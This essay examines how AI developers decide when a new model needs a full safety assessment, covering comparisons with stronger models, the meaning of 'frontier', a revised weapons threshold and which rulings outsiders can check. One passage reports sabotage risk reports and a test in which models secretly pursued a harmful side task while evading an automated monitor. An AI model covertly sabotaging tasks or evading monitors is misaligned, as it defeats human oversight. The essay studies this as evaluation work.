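Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table that Anthropic said needed a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) bases this on the model's "strong performance across many evaluations" and cites neither a multiple nor a date. Six months had passed since the release of Opus 4, so full tests may have been due anyway, unless Anthropic had fully assessed another model in between.

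The assessment was cautious. Staff tested several checkpoints, including some without safety training, and found that different ones did best in different areas. They then took the highest score that any checkpoint had achieved on each test. Together, these scores describe a model slightly more dangerous than any that existed, which is better than underestimating the danger.

Anthropic found it hard to show that Opus 4.5 was below its threshold for automating AI research. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could rule the threshold out, so staff had to rely on judgment. They asked 18 colleagues who used the model heavily whether it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and none thought so. Their answers are informative because they knew the model well, but they were a small group and worked for the company that wanted to release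 it. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with very good scaffolding were not far from the threshold.

Anthropic promised sabotage risk reports for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Its policy already required an argument about sabotage once a model crossed the research threshold. Writing a report for every clearly better model would let Anthropic comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

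Anthropic had already written a pilot report of this kind on Opus 4. It structured the argument so that it could also apply to later models with similar abilities and risks, and ended the report with the conditions for covering a later model.

Opus 4.6 was the first model covered by the promise. In its report on the model, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". The report covers harm caused mainly by the model's own actions, so it excludes deliberate misuse by people.

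The wording of the promise varied slightly. In the Opus 4.5 card, it covered models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The passage Anthropic quoted from the Opus 4.6 card refers to models "exceeding" Opus 4.5, but Anthropic used "clearly" again when it announced the report. The difference didn't affect Opus 4.6, because Anthropic published the report anyway, but a model slightly better than Opus 4.5 would have been covered only by the version without "clearly".

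The promise worked well in its one clear application, the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had doubts and chose to publish more, so nobody had a reason to argue about whether the model was *clearly* better.

### Comparing each model with the best one

In 2026, Anthropic often argued that a new model was safe enough because a stronger model was. In May, it concluded that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview. In June, it reported that Sonnet 5 trailed its Opus and Mythos models in almost all cases. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release.

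The argument is sound if the new model is weaker at everything that matters. If Mythos 5 can't automate AI research, and Sonnet 5 does worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of that skill, then Sonnet 5 probably can't either. The argument is less reliable when the new model is weaker only on average. Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests" and concluded that it was also below the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy. That finding alone doesn't support the conclusion, which depends on the separate comparisons Anthropic made for AI research and for weapons.

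Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, has uneven skills. It is generally well below Anthropic's best models, but it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Because the model was "not at the frontier", the company used only automated tests for weapons and left out the trials with experts. This is a reasonable way to save experts' time, and the automated tests did catch the RNA result. However, they would be less likely to catch an unexpected skill, such as guiding a novice through a failed experiment.

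Anthropic accepts that the argument doesn't work for misalignment, since a weaker model can still behave badly. It therefore tested whether Haiku 5.5 could secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. When the automated monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

The decision on Opus 5 was closer. On automated tests related to new kinds of weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic decided from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area, so it released Opus 5 with the same protections as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had broader safeguards that restricted biology research useful for both good and harm. Anthropic may well be right, as automated tests miss much of what an expert would notice, but its short summary doesn't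 describe the other evidence on which it based the decision.

Anthropic's two September releases were small steps in AI research ability. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 comparable to or slightly stronger than Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1. Because the group of models used for comparison grows with each published analysis, a series of small steps like these might never count as significant. Anthropic's summaries call each model its most capable general release to date but don't use the policy's phrase, "significantly more capable". The summaries alone therefore don't show whether Anthropic thought either model required a separate analysis.

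### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers in April 2025 without a system card, and people in the AI community criticised the company for publishing no safety details. OpenAI responded that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Whether that was a good answer depends on what "frontier" means. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a large gain over the model that many programmers would have been using. But OpenAI was about to release o3, a reasoning model, and a developer can fairly claim that a model well behind its best one adds little danger. The critics and the company could both be right because they were comparing GPT-4.1 with different models.

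OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini, released a few days after GPT-4.1, as the first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so the beta version, with its 2x rule, still applied to GPT-4.1. That rule depended on how much the model had grown. Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" therefore doesn't show whether the rule required a new evaluation.

OpenAI responded to the criticism in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety results. The scores that eWeek lists cover factual accuracy, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. They don't measure whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so they don't show whether OpenAI was right to treat it as a minor release. For o3 and o4-mini, by contrast, OpenAI announced that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found both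 models below the High threshold in all three areas.

By November, OpenAI was publishing at least a short document with an update of this kind. Its GPT-5.1 addendum gave "updated baseline safety metrics", including new tests covering users who show signs of psychosis or mania, or who become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

Google DeepMind's choice of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference model for Gemini 3.5 Flash raises the same question. Unlike OpenAI in April 2025, Google named the reference model in the model card, so readers could see which earlier assessment it was using and disagree with the choice. The question should not arise for Gemini 4 Argon until Google updates it, because a new frontier model automatically gets a full assessment.

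### A threshold that moved between rulings

A developer can also change the outcome of a test by redefining the level that counts as dangerous. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had covered models that could significantly help people who wanted to build such weapons, to cover models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading experts.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He thought Anthropic had wrongly assumed that a lack of top experts was the only obstacle that mattered. He also objected to the Opus 4.8 system card, where Anthropic called the change a clarification, although the policy itself calls it a revision. Anthropic's stated reason was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

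He is right about the label. If a model could cross the old threshold but not the new one, the company has changed the standard, not just explained it. It is harder to say whether the new standard is worse, because a threshold that many harmless models cross would be of little use.

The change mattered when Anthropic decided in September that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were below the threshold. Its main reason was that their weaknesses, such as poor scientific ideas, prevented them from substituting for scarce human expertise. That reason directly answers the new question, but it would have been a weaker answer to the old one, because a model with few original ideas might still be a significant help.

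### Which rulings an outsider could check

Anyone can confirm that less than six months separated Opus 4 from Opus 4.1, but people outside Anthropic cannot confirm any of its four rulings on the 4x condition. The scores for Opus 4.1 do make the ruling on that model believable.

Outsiders can partly check the rulings of 2026 by running public benchmarks on two public models and seeing which does better. This is an advantage of comparing models by capability instead of compute. The check works least well for dangerous skills. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has filters for subjects such as biology and hacking, and Anthropic's apps send filtered requests to the latest Opus model. Someone who used the app in August to compare Fable 5 with Opus 5 on sensitive biology would often have received answers from Opus 5 in both cases.

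Outside testers with special access can learn more than those without it. Anthropic says METR's findings from testing Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were consistent with Anthropic's own conclusions on AI research. However, METR's work doesn't settle whether Anthropic's rulings on weapons were correct.

Anthropic published only one overall comparison as a number in these summaries, and it is hard to interpret. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's capability index and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. The scores support the ruling that Sonnet 5.5 was not the more capable model, but the summary doesn't explain how significant a gap of 1.19 points is. If Anthropic published the index for every release, along with the gap it would regard as significant, readers could track how small changes add up.

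According to the summary for Opus 5.5, the model scored 55.8% on a test made from real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85%. Outsiders can't run the test, but they can compare the score with the level that would concern Anthropic. If a later model scores 80% and Anthropic calls it a minor update, they can cite the score and ask why.
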